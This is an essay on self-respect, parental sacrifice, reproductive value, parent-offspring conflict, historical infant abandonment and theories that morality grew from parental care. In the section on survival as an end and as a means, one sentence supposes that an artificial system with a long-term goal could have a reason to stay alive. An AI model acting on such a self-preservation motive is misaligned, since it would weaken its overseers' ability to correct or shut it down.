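In Rousseau's story, a solitary man who loses his food to a stronger one feels no more insulted than if an animal had taken it. Once people want esteem, they see contempt behind an injury and often find the contempt harder to bear than the injury. The anger research fits this rather well. But humans did not start out solitary. They descend from apes that already lived in groups, so a concern with what others think is probably as natural as hunger.

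The contrast doesn't depend on the history, because enough food can satisfy everyone's hunger, whereas not everyone can come first. But *amour-propre* need not be a wish to come first. *Rousseau on Amour-Propre* argues that the rank people properly claim out of *amour-propre* is that of a human being, which everyone can hold at once and which rules out subjugating others.

### Self-worth as a moral value

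*Servility and self-respect*, a 1973 paper by the American philosopher Thomas Hill, describes a deferential wife. She buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites his friends, and moves to a new city for his career, counting her own friendships as unimportant by comparison. She seldom forms interests of her own, and when she does, she ranks them below his. She is happy and proud to serve him. Hill thought that something was morally wrong with her attitude, but he also saw that nobody seems to have a right to complain if she sacrifices only her own interests.

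She need not lack self-esteem. Her husband values her and she is proud of what she does, so her self-esteem might be high on Leary's gauge. She also has no unsatisfied appetite. In a later essay, *Self-respect reconsidered*, Hill says that servile people fail to appreciate their equal basic rights, either because they don't know they have them or because they value them too little.

Hill's argument starts from the premise that people have equal moral standing simply because they are people. The wife's interests therefore matter as much as her husband's, and she is wrong to treat them as mattering less, however content she is. Kant based the premise on the dignity of rational beings, and he concluded that people have a duty to respect themselves as well as others. Someone who rejects equal standing can reject the conclusion, but will then find it harder to explain why a husband is wrong to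 think himself superior to his wife.

Philosophers call this kind of self-worth recognition self-respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on respect distinguishes it from evaluative self-respect, which a person earns by living up to her standards. Both differ from self-esteem, which a successful thug can have a lot of. A person's belief about her own standing, unlike her hunger, can be correct or mistaken, and she can give reasons for it. Those reasons also apply to other people, so if she may object to contempt because she is a person, everyone else may too. That makes self-worth a moral value in a way that the wish to come first is not.

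The hardest case for Hill is a wife who has thought about her role and endorses it. Garnett, in *Ghost-Written Lives*, argues that her deference may come from her deepest values and that choosing it may be fully autonomous. He defines deference as treating another person's desires as weighty reasons, regardless of what those desires are for. This differs from love, since a loving wife might refuse to buy her husband the cigarettes that are killing him, while a purely deferential one would buy them because he wants them. Garnett concludes that a deferential life contains less autonomy even if a woman chose it autonomously.

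His objection concerns her freedom and Hill's concerns her standing, so a person could accept either without the other. Garnett also points out that many women defer because their alternatives are worse. A woman who knowingly defers to keep a home and an income may have an accurate view of her own worth, in which case she is not servile, though her situation is unjust.

### A martyr and a neglectful parent

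Suppose a government will execute a woman unless she renounces her faith, and she refuses. Her drive to stay alive may be as strong as anyone's, and she may be terrified. Whether she acts against her self-interest depends on what she believes. If she expects to go to heaven, refusing may seem to her the best thing she can do for herself, but if she expects nothing after death, she gives up her whole future for something she cares about more.

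Neither answer settles whether she has self-worth. She may refuse because she thinks it beneath her to lie about what matters most, in which case her sense of her own worth helps lead to her death. Another woman might refuse because she thinks her life is worth nothing. Hampton (1993), in *Selflessness and the Loss of Self*, holds that serving others is commendable only if it has the right connection to a person's will and her conception of herself. By that standard the two refusals are very different, though they might look the same to a witness.

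A mother who skips meals, puts off seeing a doctor and never has an evening to herself still has a drive for self-preservation. She is hungry and tired, and she worries about the lump she has not had examined. Her choices imply a high trade-off ratio for her children, perhaps well above one, but the ratio is not a measure of what she thinks of herself. She may put her own needs aside while a child is ill and still believe they matter as much as anyone's. She will then expect the father to take his turn and resent it if he does not. If she believes she has no right to ask him, she is closer to the deferential wife.

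One test is to ask what she would say if her grown-up daughter lived like this. If she would tell her daughter to rest and see a doctor, she is holding herself to a standard she would reject for someone else in the same position. In a note to *The Wisdom of the Egoist* (1997), Hampton quotes the founder of an organisation called Mothers Matter, who joked that mothers feel guilty about running through the park when there is laundry to do. That guilt may be reasonable on a particular day, but a mother who feels it whenever she does anything for herself probably underestimates what she is owed. This may not be her fault, since Hampton also blames societies that repeatedly make the same groups choose between caring for others and developing themselves.

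### Survival as an end and as a means

Airlines tell parents to put on their own oxygen masks before helping their children. Hampton mentions the rule as an obvious lesson that people often miss. The usual reason for it is that an unconscious parent cannot help anyone. On this reasoning, the parent's survival is a means to the child's, wanted only because it lets the parent help. Someone who wants to survive for its own sake wants it even when it serves no other goal.

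Wanting to survive for its own sake is easy to confuse with wanting to survive as a means to another goal, because both usually lead to the same behaviour. The difference shows when the other goal no longer depends on the person's survival. Suppose a mother says she wants to live for her son, then learns that he will be just as happy and well cared for without her. If she no longer minds dying, she wanted survival as a means. Most mothers would still want to live. However, many of them would not want to spend thirty years in a permanent coma, so they may value the experiences and relationships in their lives for their own sake, more than life itself.

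Fear belongs in neither category. A man who has decided to die may still struggle for air, because the reflex does not depend on whether he wants to survive. Someone who felt no fear would still have a reason to stay alive if she had work only she could finish, and the same could be true of an artificial system with a long-term goal.

The drive to survive, like parental love, evolved because it helped animals reproduce, but that does not make reproduction the motive. A mother who valued her life only as a means to her children's welfare would decide whether to enter a burning house by what was likely to be best for them. If she also wants to live for her own sake, her death would be a loss even if her children managed well without her.

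## How much a parent will risk for its young

A mother who wants to live for her own sake, and also wants her child to live, will occasionally have to choose between the two. Natural selection favours parents that weigh the danger to themselves against the improvement in their young's chances. A parent that always put its own safety first would lose young that a small risk could have saved, while one that always put its young first would die defending litters that were almost certainly lost, and would have no more. How much danger a parent will accept for a given improvement differs between species, and within a species it changes with the age of the parent, the age of the young and the number of others who depend on the parent.

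### Reproductive value

In the earlier example of a mother defending her pup in a den, selection favoured defence up to a 15 per cent risk of death if she could expect two more surviving young. A mother near the end of her breeding life has less to lose, and reproductive value measures how much less. Rodrigues and Gardner (2021), in *Reproductive value and the evolution of altruism*, explain that how much an altruist values her relatives depends on their relatedness to her and on how well they can pass on their own genes. They add that biologists have paid far more attention to relatedness.

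When lives are at stake, Hamilton's rule becomes:

relatedness × rise in the child's chance of survival × child's reproductive value > parent's risk of death × parent's reproductive value

If a rescue improves a child's prospects as much as defence improved the pup's, the left side is again 0.3. The break-even risk is then 0.3 divided by how many fewer children would survive if the parent died.

We can now compare three mothers. The first is young and can expect three more children. The second is older and can expect only half a child more, on average. The third is as old as the second but has two younger children at home, each of whom would be 40 percentage points less likely to survive without her.

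| Mother | Future children lost if she dies | Living children lost if she dies | Total | Break-even risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, no other children | 3 | 0 | 3 | 10% |
| Older, no other children | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 60% |
| Older, two younger children | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 23% |

A parent who stands outside a burning house holding a younger child's hand, while an older one is trapped inside, is in the third mother's position. The real thresholds would all be somewhat lower, because the rescued child will also need a mother afterward.

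Taken literally, the rule implies that a woman past the menopause with no dependent children should accept any risk for a grandchild. In *Inclusive fitness forces of selection in an age-structured population*, Roper, Green and colleagues (2023) explain that this is usually wrong because an animal's survival also affects its relatives, which their model includes as part of what Hamilton called "inclusive reproductive value". If grandmothers help to keep the young alive, selection can go on favouring their survival after their last birth. Roper and colleagues also mention the opposite case, in which relatives gain from a death because it leaves them more food or space.

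Researchers have tested the prediction about age in many mammals, and about half of the studies have found that animals with less future ahead of them do more for their relatives. Old female langurs, for example, do more than young ones to defend their troop. Most of these studies used age as a substitute for reproductive value, which is imprecise because an old mother may also be more experienced or weaker than a young one.

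### Birds and their predators

Comparisons between species are a better test, because similar birds can have very different life expectancies. In 2001 Cameron Ghalambor and Thomas Martin published an analysis of 182 songbirds showing that southern species tend to live longer and lay fewer eggs at a time than northern ones. Milius's *When parents let kids go hungry* describes the accompanying experiment. Ghalambor and Martin chose five pairs of ecologically similar species, with one northern and one southern species in each pair, and played predator calls near their nests.

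Hawks eat adult birds. When the southern parents heard a hawk, they stayed hidden and let their chicks go hungry, while the northern parents took the risk and kept feeding theirs. Jays kill nestlings but not adults. When the northern parents heard a jay, they made fewer feeding trips, since each trip might have led it to the nest, while the southern parents kept feeding as usual. So the northern parents were protecting the brood at some risk to themselves, rather than simply being bolder. The southern parents did the reverse, as the rule predicts for parents with more breeding seasons ahead of them.

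Five pairs is a small sample, and the northern parents also had more chicks in the nest, so each feeding trip may have been worth more. Oteyza, Mouton and Martin (2021), in *Adult survival probability and body size affect parental risk-taking across latitudes*, tested 40 species from temperate and tropical regions. During incubation, they made the area around the nest seem dangerous to adults, then timed how long the parents took to return. Species with higher adult survival waited longer. Small species also waited longer than large ones, probably because predators are more dangerous to them. This result contradicts some earlier studies.

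The theory behind these experiments assumes that caring for young now reduces a parent's chance of breeding later. *The optimal clutch size revisited* (Winder, Simons and Burke, 2025) seems to challenge that assumption. It combined data on more than 30 bird species and found that raising young had little effect on the parents' survival, unless experimenters made them work unusually hard. If that is right, ordinary feeding wears birds out less than biologists thought. But the hawk experiments involve a different danger, since a hawk can kill a healthy parent on a single trip.

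The risk a parent accepts can also change within one breeding season. In *Brood Awakening*, Sieder, Scherler and colleagues (2025) placed a live eagle owl near red kite nests, with a net beside it, and measured how quickly the parents attacked by how soon they flew into the net. Pairs given extra food had chicks in better condition. These parents defended their chicks less than other parents did when the chicks were small, but more when the chicks were nearly ready to fly. Without extra food, defence stayed about the same throughout.

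Sieder and colleagues think two opposing influences explain the results. Young chicks are more vulnerable, so they gain more from protection, but older chicks are more likely to live to breed. Among hungry broods the two influences may cancel out. This is plausible, but an explanation with two opposing influences can fit almost any result, and the change in the well-fed broods is better evidence for it than the lack of change in the hungry ones.

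### How a mother rat stops freezing

Selection can only shape the brain so that an animal reacts roughly as it would if it calculated its reproductive value, which no bird or rat does. Researchers have found part of the mechanism in rats.

A rat that cannot escape from a threat usually freezes. Meyza and Knapska (2017), in *Why mother rats protect their children*, point out that freezing may save a lone rat, because a predator may not notice it, but is not an option for a mother with young. Rickenbacher, Perry and colleagues (2017), in *Freezing suppression by oxytocin in central amygdala allows alternate defensive behaviours*, studied what mothers do instead. They gave mother rats three mild electric shocks, each paired with the smell of peppermint. The next day, eight mothers smelled peppermint again alone, and another eight smelled it with six of their pups.

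Mothers who were alone froze for more than 80 per cent of the time after the smell arrived, compared with less than 1 per cent for mothers with pups. How mothers with pups responded depended on the stage of motherhood. Those who had given birth four to six days earlier spent 45 per cent of the time dealing with the threat, for instance by pushing bedding towards the tube that the smell came from. Those with pups of about three weeks, which can wander off, spent 72 per cent of the time nursing, grooming or otherwise staying close to them. The mothers of older pups turned their attention to the tube when given younger pups. New mothers given older pups did not change their behaviour, so it seems to depend more on their own condition than on the pups'.

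The researchers then injected an oxytocin-blocking drug into the mothers' central amygdala, a part of the brain that controls reactions to threats. Mothers given the drug froze about 60 per cent of the time even though their pups were there, while mothers without it hardly froze. The drug made no difference to contact with the pups when the mothers had never learned to fear peppermint, so it was not simply making them worse mothers. The drug also affected what the pups learned. Two or three days later, pups whose mothers had not received it froze about 20 per cent of the time when they smelled peppermint alone, compared with 3 per cent for pups whose mothers had.

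Oxytocin seems to suppress freezing, one form of self-defence, so that a mother rat can do something else. It is not the source of her attachment here, just as it was not in the voles that bonded without its receptor. The mechanism may not have evolved for parenting. Rats of both sexes freeze less when other rats are with them, and Rickenbacher and colleagues accept that the effect of the pups is probably an instance of this. Meyza and Knapska overstate the finding when they write that oxytocin makes a mother rat willing to put her life in danger. These mothers faced a smell that they associated with brief shocks, and nobody varied the danger to see when they would give up.

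### Why mother and child disagree

A child's interests favour its mother taking more risk to save it than her own interests do. In the example of the young mother, selection favours a rescue up to a 10 per cent risk of death. The child's break-even point is a 20 per cent risk to her, because its own survival counts twice as much to it as that of each future sibling it would lose if she died. The same two-to-one rule governs its demands for food.

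Robert Trivers described this conflict in 1974, mainly in connection with food. Suppose that a month of nursing raises a newborn's chance of survival by 4 percentage points, that this benefit halves every year, and that each month of nursing delays the mother's next pregnancy, a loss to her equivalent to 1 percentage point of a later child's survival. The mother's best stopping point is 24 months, when the benefit has fallen to 1 point, while the child's is 36 months, when it has fallen to half a point. If the later children will have a different father, the child is related to them by only a quarter, and its best stopping point is 48 months.

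For the first two years, selection favours continued nursing in both mother and child. During the third year, it favours a mother that insists on weaning and a child that resists. After that, if the siblings are full siblings, it favours weaning in both. The arithmetic doesn't show who will win the conflict. A child's crying might get it more milk, or mothers might evolve to ignore some of the crying. Godfray (1995), in *Evolutionary theory of parent-offspring conflict*, reported widespread dissatisfaction that the theory had produced few testable predictions, and hoped that models of how conflicts end would do better than models of how large they could be.

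Todd Jones and colleagues later found, in a study reported by Courthouse News, that songbird parents in 12 of 18 American species get their young out of the nest early. A chick that stays longer is more likely to survive, but leaving it there may reduce the success of the brood as a whole. This is close to what Trivers predicted, and in this case the parents seem to prevail.

### Conflict in pregnancy

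According to Crespi and Semeniuk (2004), Trivers expected an offspring inside its mother to use "chemical tactics". From 1993, the evolutionary biologist David Haig worked out what these might be in humans. Early in pregnancy, cells from the embryo's side of the placenta invade the lining of the womb and widen the arteries that supply it, which leaves the mother with less control over how much blood reaches the placenta. The placenta can also release hormones directly into her blood.

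One of these hormones, placental lactogen, makes the mother's body respond less to insulin, so sugar stays in her blood longer after a meal and more of it reaches the fetus. The mother responds by producing more insulin. Haig thought this was a sign of conflict, because if a higher sugar level suited mother and fetus equally, she could reach it by making less insulin, and the placenta would not need to weaken insulin's effect. In most pregnancies the two effects roughly balance. When the mother cannot produce enough insulin, she develops gestational diabetes.

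Haig's theory also predicts a conflict between the genes a fetus inherits from its mother and those from its father. The mother may have later children with a different father, and the first father's genes lose nothing if she has fewer of those children. Selection should therefore favour paternal copies that take more from her. In mice, the gene for a growth factor called IGF2 is active in the fetus mainly when it comes from the father, and pups without a working paternal copy are born small. A gene that helps remove the growth factor is active mainly when it comes from the mother, and pups without a working maternal copy are born large.

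The mouse genes are stronger evidence for conflict than the hormones. A hormone that raises the mother's blood sugar could be a way for the fetus to signal what it needs, which would benefit both of them. Two genes with opposite effects, each active only when it comes from a particular parent, are harder to explain by cooperation alone. Crespi and Semeniuk propose that conflict between parents and offspring helped cause live birth and placentas to evolve. If any of this is right, a mother's body limits what she gives a child long before she can decide about it. This doesn't imply that she loves the child less, since neither she nor the fetus intends the conflict.

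### When human mothers give up a baby

The anthropologist Sarah Hrdy has argued that a human mother's commitment to a newborn also depends on her circumstances. *The Past, Present, and Future of the Human Family* (Hrdy, 2001) starts with a case that seems to show that maternal instinct does not exist. Of the 21,000 babies born in Paris in 1780, about 20,000 were fed by a woman other than their mother. Most were sent to wet nurses in the countryside, where many died.

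Hrdy uses household finances to dispute the view of nineteenth-century reformers that mothers who sent their babies to wet nurses wanted to be rid of them. A Parisian artisan earned 20 to 25 livres a month, his wife earned about half as much, and a rural wet nurse charged seven or eight. The nurse's fee took about two thirds of the wife's wages, but the family business might fail without the wife's work. Parents who paid more generally gave the child a better chance of survival. About 80 per cent of babies lived if their mother or a live-in nurse fed them, and 60 to 70 per cent if their parents sent them to a nurse and kept up the payments. For much of the period, only 10 to 20 per cent of abandoned babies survived. Parents who wanted their baby dead would have had no reason to spend a third of an artisan's wage on keeping it alive.

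Many mothers did abandon their babies. In 1831, 24 per cent of the women who gave birth at La Maternité, a charity hospital in Paris, left their baby at the foundling home across the street. Reformers then made one group of poor mothers stay with their babies and breastfeed them for eight days, and 10 per cent of that group abandoned them. Hrdy notes that nobody knows what happened to the families afterwards, and some mothers may have kept their babies because they felt watched. But the stay did not make the mothers any richer, so the lower rate probably had something to do with the time they spent with their babies.

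Hrdy's explanation is that a primate mother takes about three days to learn to recognise her baby, roughly as long as her milk takes to come in. Nursing then strengthens the attachment. In those first days, before she is attached to the baby, a woman can decide that she cannot afford a child. Hrdy notes that none of the "indifferent" mothers in eighteenth-century France were breastfeeding, and that the family usually removed the baby quickly.

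Whether a mother keeps her young also depends on how much help she has. Tamarins are small South American monkeys that often have twins and rely on others to carry them. In one captive colony, mothers with older offspring to help them abandoned 12 per cent of their infants, and mothers with no help abandoned 57 per cent. Abandonment is otherwise very rare among monkeys and apes. Hrdy thinks that women resemble tamarins in this because human children also need more than a mother can provide alone.

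The spacing of births has a similar effect. Women in nomadic foraging societies typically had a child every three to five years, since frequent nursing delays ovulation. A baby that arrives much sooner competes with a brother or sister who still needs carrying and feeding. If the mother can keep only one alive, the older child has the higher reproductive value, because it has already survived the most dangerous years. Hrdy lists closely spaced births as one of the main risk factors for the killing of newborns, along with the mother's youth and a lack of support. Wet nursing shortened the gap between births. Mothers in Lyon who sent their babies away could conceive again within months, and many had 12 to 16 children.

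### Is there a maternal instinct?

Several scholars drew the opposite conclusion from the same history. The historian Edward Shorter wrote that mothers in traditional Europe did not care. The French philosopher Elisabeth Badinter accepted that mothers can love their children, but she asked how love could be an instinct if a woman could keep one child and send another away. The anthropologist Nancy Scheper-Hughes, who had lived among very poor mothers in Brazil, concluded that societies produce mother love, and she called the idea that it is universal and innate a bourgeois myth.

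Hrdy agrees that no single urge makes every woman devote herself to every baby, but she disputes the assumption that other animals have such an urge. Underweight prairie dogs abandon their litters, and some mice put their effort into the strongest pups. Giving up a baby therefore does not set human mothers apart from other mammals. In her view, mothers have a set of biological responses to babies, and circumstances affect whether those responses lead to attachment.

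The weakness of this reply is that if both devotion and abandonment support the theory, it is hard to see what would count against it. The theory can be tested only by its predictions about when mothers will do each, and some of those predictions are not distinctive. Anyone would expect more abandonment among women with no money and no help, whether or not women had evolved to respond to those conditions. The effect of timing is better evidence, because a woman who was only weighing her prospects would have no obvious reason to change her mind after a week of breastfeeding.

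The same objection applies to evolutionary explanations of infanticide by young mothers. The reproductive-value rule implies that a girl of sixteen loses less by giving up a newborn than a woman of forty, because she has many more chances to have children. Teenagers commit about half of the killings right after birth, according to Hrdy, although they have far fewer than half of all babies. But a pregnant teenager is also more likely to be poor, alone, inexperienced and hiding the pregnancy from her parents. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare mothers of different ages who have the same money and support.

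Another criticism is that scientists treat themselves as separate from what they observe. Lesnik-Oberstein (2015), in *Motherhood, evolutionary psychology and mirror neurons*, uses Hrdy's later book *Mothers and Others* as an example. Mirror neurons are brain cells that fire both when an animal acts and when it watches another animal act. Lesnik-Oberstein argues that researchers who use them to explain empathy already assume they can tell acting from watching and one person's feelings from another's. She also objects that Hrdy does not answer feminist critics of science such as Donna Haraway, who argue that scientists' social positions affect what they see as natural.

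The argument about mirror neurons has little bearing on how many babies Parisians abandoned, and Lesnik-Oberstein says that her aim is not to criticise theories of motherhood as such. The worry about observers is more relevant. Hrdy had conceded in 2001 that biologists used to see female animals as tireless mothers because they expected women to be like that. She thought field research had corrected the error by following individual females and recording how much they differed. A critic could reply that the mother Hrdy describes, who juggles work and children and looks for reliable childcare, closely resembles a working woman in the 1990s. But this picture led Hrdy to look for a link between the help mothers had and abandonment, and other researchers can check whether it exists.

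### Whether protecting children is a fixed value

Neither humans nor any other animal described here has a fixed value that makes parents protect every child whatever the sacrifice. But almost all people seem to care deeply about a child once they have accepted it as theirs. Nisa, a !Kung woman from southern Africa, lived among people who lost half of their children before adulthood, and all five of hers died. She said she "almost died of the pain", which is hard to reconcile with the theory that mothers who expect to lose children protect themselves by not loving them.

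Behaviour is also an imperfect guide to what people value. A servant who left her baby at a foundling home may have believed as firmly as anyone that children should be safe, but thought she couldn't keep her own baby safe herself. Her society may have shared that belief and still done very little for her child. The variation in how often parents abandon their babies is therefore compatible with a shared belief that a child's safety matters, but not with the idea that biology determines for everyone how much a parent must sacrifice or how soon after birth the obligation begins.

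People's moral judgements also do not follow the trade-off that selection favours. In the worked example, selection favours the older mother, who has no other children, taking six times as much risk as the young one. Few people would tell a woman in her forties that she has six times as strong a duty to run into a fire. They are more likely to think that the two women's lives are equally valuable, regardless of how many children each can still have.

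If commitment depends on circumstances, changing a mother's circumstances may protect more babies than telling her what she ought to feel. A California law that took effect in 2001 allowed mothers to leave a newborn at a hospital emergency ward without penalty, but only within 72 hours of birth. Hrdy thought this was better than punishing them, but she objected to the deadline because it makes an undecided mother choose before her milk has come in. She proposed giving women weeks to decide and a safe place to spend that time with the baby.

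## From care for offspring to moral values

A nurse who takes in an abandoned newborn is protecting a child who is not hers. Selection for parental care explains why people look after their own children, but not why she minds what happens to this one, or why she thinks other people ought to mind too. Several thinkers have tried to explain both by arguing that morality grew out of parental care. Their thesis combines four claims:

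1. Natural selection produced parents who care about their own young.
2. The same disposition came to cover mates, other relatives, friends and some strangers.
3. Memory, language and learning turned this care into judgements about how people ought to act.
4. Those judgements make up most of morality.

Research on mammals supports the first claim well. The others need separate evidence, because a rat can take good care of her pups without having any morality.

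### Darwin on conscience

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Darwin proposed that any animal with strong social instincts, including affection between parents and young, would acquire a conscience once its intellect came close to the human level. Two years earlier, Alfred Russel Wallace, who had discovered natural selection independently, had publicly doubted that it could explain the human mind or human morality. Hale (2021), in *Charles Darwin, sexual selection and the evolution of other-regarding ethics*, points out that Darwin traced the moral sentiments to affection, while most earlier writers had traced them to self-interested reasoning.

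The young of many social animals stay with their parents for a long time. Darwin thought that pleasure in company probably began as affection between parent and child and then extended to the rest of the group, partly through habit but mainly because animals that kept together escaped more dangers. He distinguished love from sympathy, since a mother can passionately love a sleeping baby without feeling sympathy for it at that moment. Adam Smith had argued that the sight of a hungry man revives our own memories of hunger, and that we help him partly to relieve our own discomfort. Darwin objected that a stranger's suffering should then move us as much as a friend's, when in fact we feel more sympathy for those we love.

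Conscience also requires memory. Suppose a man lets his neighbour drown because he is afraid to go into the water. His fear ends once the danger is over, and he can hardly recall how it felt. His sympathy for his neighbour and his concern for what other people think of him both last. Whenever he remembers the drowning, he compares a faded fear with feelings he still has, and he feels remorse. Language makes the remorse worse, because the community can tell him what it expected of him. He resolves to act differently, and with enough practice he may come to do so without a struggle.

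This explanation of remorse works best when the selfish motive is brief. Ambition can last a lifetime, and Darwin admitted that the wish for another man's property may be as persistent as any desire. He called a man "essentially a bad man" if his harmful desires remain strong in memory and he lacks the sympathy that would make him mind disapproval. But how long a desire lasts doesn't make it bad to act on it. The explanation also works equally well for rules unrelated to care. Darwin observed that men who refused to fight a duel suffered agonies of shame, and that a Hindu who had eaten unclean food might feel more remorse than after a theft. He had explained why people feel bound by their community's rules, but not why so many of those rules protect children or forbid killing.

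Sympathy beyond the family is also hard to explain. Darwin argued that communities with the most sympathetic members would flourish and rear the most offspring. But within such a community, a member who accepts help and gives none may do better than the rest. Hale describes a long dispute over what Darwin meant. The philosopher Michael Ruse thinks Darwin believed in selection between individuals, while the historian Robert Richards thinks he meant selection between groups made up largely of relatives, which would bring Darwin's view close to Hamilton's. Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson attribute a broader kind of group selection to Darwin.

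If Richards is right, selection extends sympathy only about as far as kin. Darwin thought reason extended it further. As tribes joined into nations, he wrote, people would see by the simplest reasoning that they ought to extend their sympathies to fellow citizens they had never met, and after that only an artificial barrier would keep them from sympathizing with the rest of humanity. His evidence that early morality applied only within the tribe came largely from travellers' reports about peoples he called savages. Those reports are unreliable evidence about the peoples they describe, and even less reliable about human ancestors.

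### Churchland and the enlarged self

In Patricia Churchland's version of the thesis, care for others develops from self-regard. She argues in The Montreal Review that evolution modified the brain circuits mammals use to look after themselves, so that these circuits also respond to the needs of offspring, mates and kin. A mother knows that her baby is a separate creature, but a threat to the baby alarms her much as a threat to herself would. Churchland calls the self and these others together "me-and-mine". Humans can extend this concern to friends, business contacts and even strangers, though less intensely. Cato described the same order of development in Cicero's dialogue, with attachment to oneself coming first.

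The proposal is plausible because evolution often adapts old parts to new uses. The preoptic area, which governs parental care in rodents, also helps to regulate body temperature. However, neighbouring cells there can have quite different functions, as the cells for parenting and mating do in mice, so a shared location is weak evidence that one system developed from the other. Churchland also gives oxytocin a central role, which is doubtful now that voles without a working oxytocin receptor have turned out to form bonds. Her theory could still hold if other molecules share that role.

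Churchland explains norms by two further changes. Mammals became better at predicting what others would feel and do, and the front of the human brain expanded, which improved learning and self-control. Children pick up the practices of their group because approval is pleasant and exclusion hurts. People also invent new practices to solve problems. Churchland says a family may be honest without ever stating a rule about honesty, but to prevent squabbling it will state who chops the wood and who milks the cow. In her view, explicit rules are rough attempts to express values that already existed.

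According to the Gifford Lectures summary of Churchland's book *Braintrust*, she holds that moral behaviour differs from other social behaviour only in having more serious effects. But seriousness does not seem to be the difference, because a surgeon's honest mistake may do far more harm than cheating one's sister out of ten pounds, and only the cheating is dishonest.

The step from problem-solving to norms has a larger gap. People solve a problem relative to a goal, and in Churchland's account that goal is the future well-being of me-and-mine. Suppose a village diverts a river to its own fields and leaves the next village without water. Relative to that goal, it has solved its problem. To explain why some of the villagers think this is wrong, Churchland needs them to count the neighbours as "mine", and she has not explained why they would if it left their own fields dry.

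### Raising children together

In *Mothers and Others*, Hrdy (2009) suggests why humans in particular became so interested in one another's feelings. A chimpanzee mother keeps her newborn in almost constant contact for months and rarely lets another animal hold it. In many foraging societies, fathers, grandmothers, older children and neighbours hold and feed babies from early in life. Hrdy had argued before that a human mother's commitment may also depend on how much help she expects. A baby in that position benefits from noticing who is willing to look after it and from winning them over. Hrdy thinks that selection therefore favoured babies who paid attention to what other people felt and intended, and adults who responded to those babies, and that this happened before humans evolved very large brains or language.

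Experiments on other primates support part of the theory. In a 2014 study, Judith Burkart and colleagues compared 15 primate species, including humans, using a device that let one animal bring food within reach of others without getting any itself. Species in which mothers had more help with their young tended to provide more food. But marmosets, which did well, don't understand minds in much the way humans do, and chimpanzees, whose mothers have little help, probably understand more than marmosets do about what others see and want. Shared child-rearing may therefore explain generosity better than it explains the ability to understand other minds. Humans also don't fit neatly into either of the main ways other mammals came to share the care of young.

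A person can take a great interest in other minds without being concerned for other people, as a confidence trickster does. In Hrdy's account, a baby studies its carers to get what it needs, so the skill of reading other minds begins in self-regard. The concern comes from the adults who respond, and they have to feel it for a child who may not be theirs.

### A stranger's child

The Chinese Confucian philosopher Mencius illustrated that concern in the fourth century BC with the example of someone who suddenly sees a small child about to fall into a well. He claimed that anyone would feel alarm and compassion, and not because they wanted the parents' gratitude or a good name among their neighbours, or because they disliked the sound of the child's cries. He concluded that everyone has the beginnings of benevolence, which he compared to a sprout, but he didn't claim that everyone would run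 to help. He thought that a person who cultivates the sprout can protect the whole world, while one who neglects it cannot even look after his own parents.

Mencius relied on his readers to recognise the feeling in themselves. In 1981 the American psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues tested an idea close to his remark about the cries, that people help to end their own discomfort. Forty-four women students each watched a recording that they believed was a live broadcast of another student, Elaine. Elaine was doing a memory task while receiving electric shocks, which she obviously found very painful. After two rounds she explained that as a child she had fallen from a horse onto an electric fence. The experimenter then asked the watching student whether she would take Elaine's place.

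Half of the students had read a questionnaire in which Elaine's values and interests closely matched their own, which Batson expected to increase their sympathy. The other half had read one in which she was very different. Within each half, some students knew they could leave after the second round, and the others knew they would have to keep watching. A student who only wanted relief from an unpleasant sight could be expected to leave if allowed.

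Students who had little in common with Elaine behaved in roughly that way. Only 18 per cent offered to take the shocks when they were free to leave, compared with 64 per cent when they would have to keep watching. Of the students who resembled her, 91 per cent offered when they could leave and 82 per cent when they could not. Each group had 11 students, so the difference between the last two figures is one person.

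The results are hard to explain by saying that students helped only to escape an unpleasant sight. They do not rule out that students helped to avoid guilt, which they would still feel after leaving the room, though Batson later ran other experiments to test that. In 1997 Robert Cialdini and colleagues proposed instead that people help when they see something of themselves in the victim, which makes helping her harder to distinguish from helping themselves. Churchland could accept this, since she also explains concern for others as an extension of concern for oneself.

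But likeness cannot be the only source of sympathy. In 2005 Batson and colleagues asked students to read about someone going through painful treatment for a broken leg. The patient was another student, a child, a grown dog or a puppy. Readers felt less sympathy for the student than for any of the others. A puppy is not much like a student, but it is young and helpless, so this result fits the idea that sympathy for strangers began as care for offspring.

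Batson thinks several developments combined to produce such sympathy. Mammals evolved to nurture their young, and in humans tender feelings became an important part of this. Humans also became able to see others as having feelings and intentions, and so could recognise subtle needs. Finally, they could feel the same tenderness for someone other than their own child, perhaps by thinking of a stranger as somebody's baby.

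In 2013, the psychologist Stephanie Preston proposed a closer connection. She argued that the urge to rush to help someone comes from the same mechanism that makes a mother rat fetch a pup that has strayed from the nest. The urge should therefore be strongest when the victim is young, helpless and visibly distressed, when the danger is immediate, and when the rescuer knows what to do. The child at the well meets all the conditions that concern the victim. A famine on another continent meets few of them, which may be why it moves people less. As with other comparisons between rodent and human care, nobody has yet shown that the same cells are responsible.

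Parental care could have extended to other people's children even if helping strangers had no evolutionary advantage of its own. Suppose that helping a child in danger benefits the child ten times as much as it harms the helper, who has no time to find out whose child it is. Under Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping every such child if their average relatedness to the helper is more than one tenth. It may have been that high in a small band of relatives. Almost every child she meets in a modern city is unrelated to her, but she may still respond in the same way. It is uncertain how closely related the members of ancient bands were, since foragers today often live with many people who are not their kin.

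### From caring to duty

The person at the well may feel compassion and still wonder whether she has to act on it. The American philosopher Nel Noddings tried to answer this question in *Caring* (1984). When a mother gets up for a crying baby because she wants to, Noddings calls it natural caring, which usually takes no moral effort. Ethical caring begins when the mother would much rather stay in bed. She remembers caring for others and being cared for, recognises those relationships as good, and gets up because she wants to remain a person who cares. In *The Maternal Factor* (2010), Noddings traced natural caring to an evolved maternal instinct.

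Noddings's account is a good description of a mother with postpartum depression who feeds her baby because she thinks she should, but it is less convincing as an explanation of why she should. A man whose parents neglected him may have few memories of care to draw on, but he still owes his baby food. Noddings explains how people find the motive to do their duty, but this man's duty doesn't seem to depend on whether he can find that motive.

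Her theory also limits duties to strangers. For Noddings, caring is complete only when the other person receives it and responds. She wrote in *Caring* that she had no obligation to care for starving children in Africa, because she could not complete that caring without abandoning people to whom she already had obligations. Many of her critics concluded that an ethics of care needs a separate principle of justice. Mencius had already named sources of virtue besides compassion. He thought that benevolence grows from compassion, righteousness from shame, propriety from deference, and wisdom from a sense of right and wrong, and that people are born with the beginnings of all four virtues.

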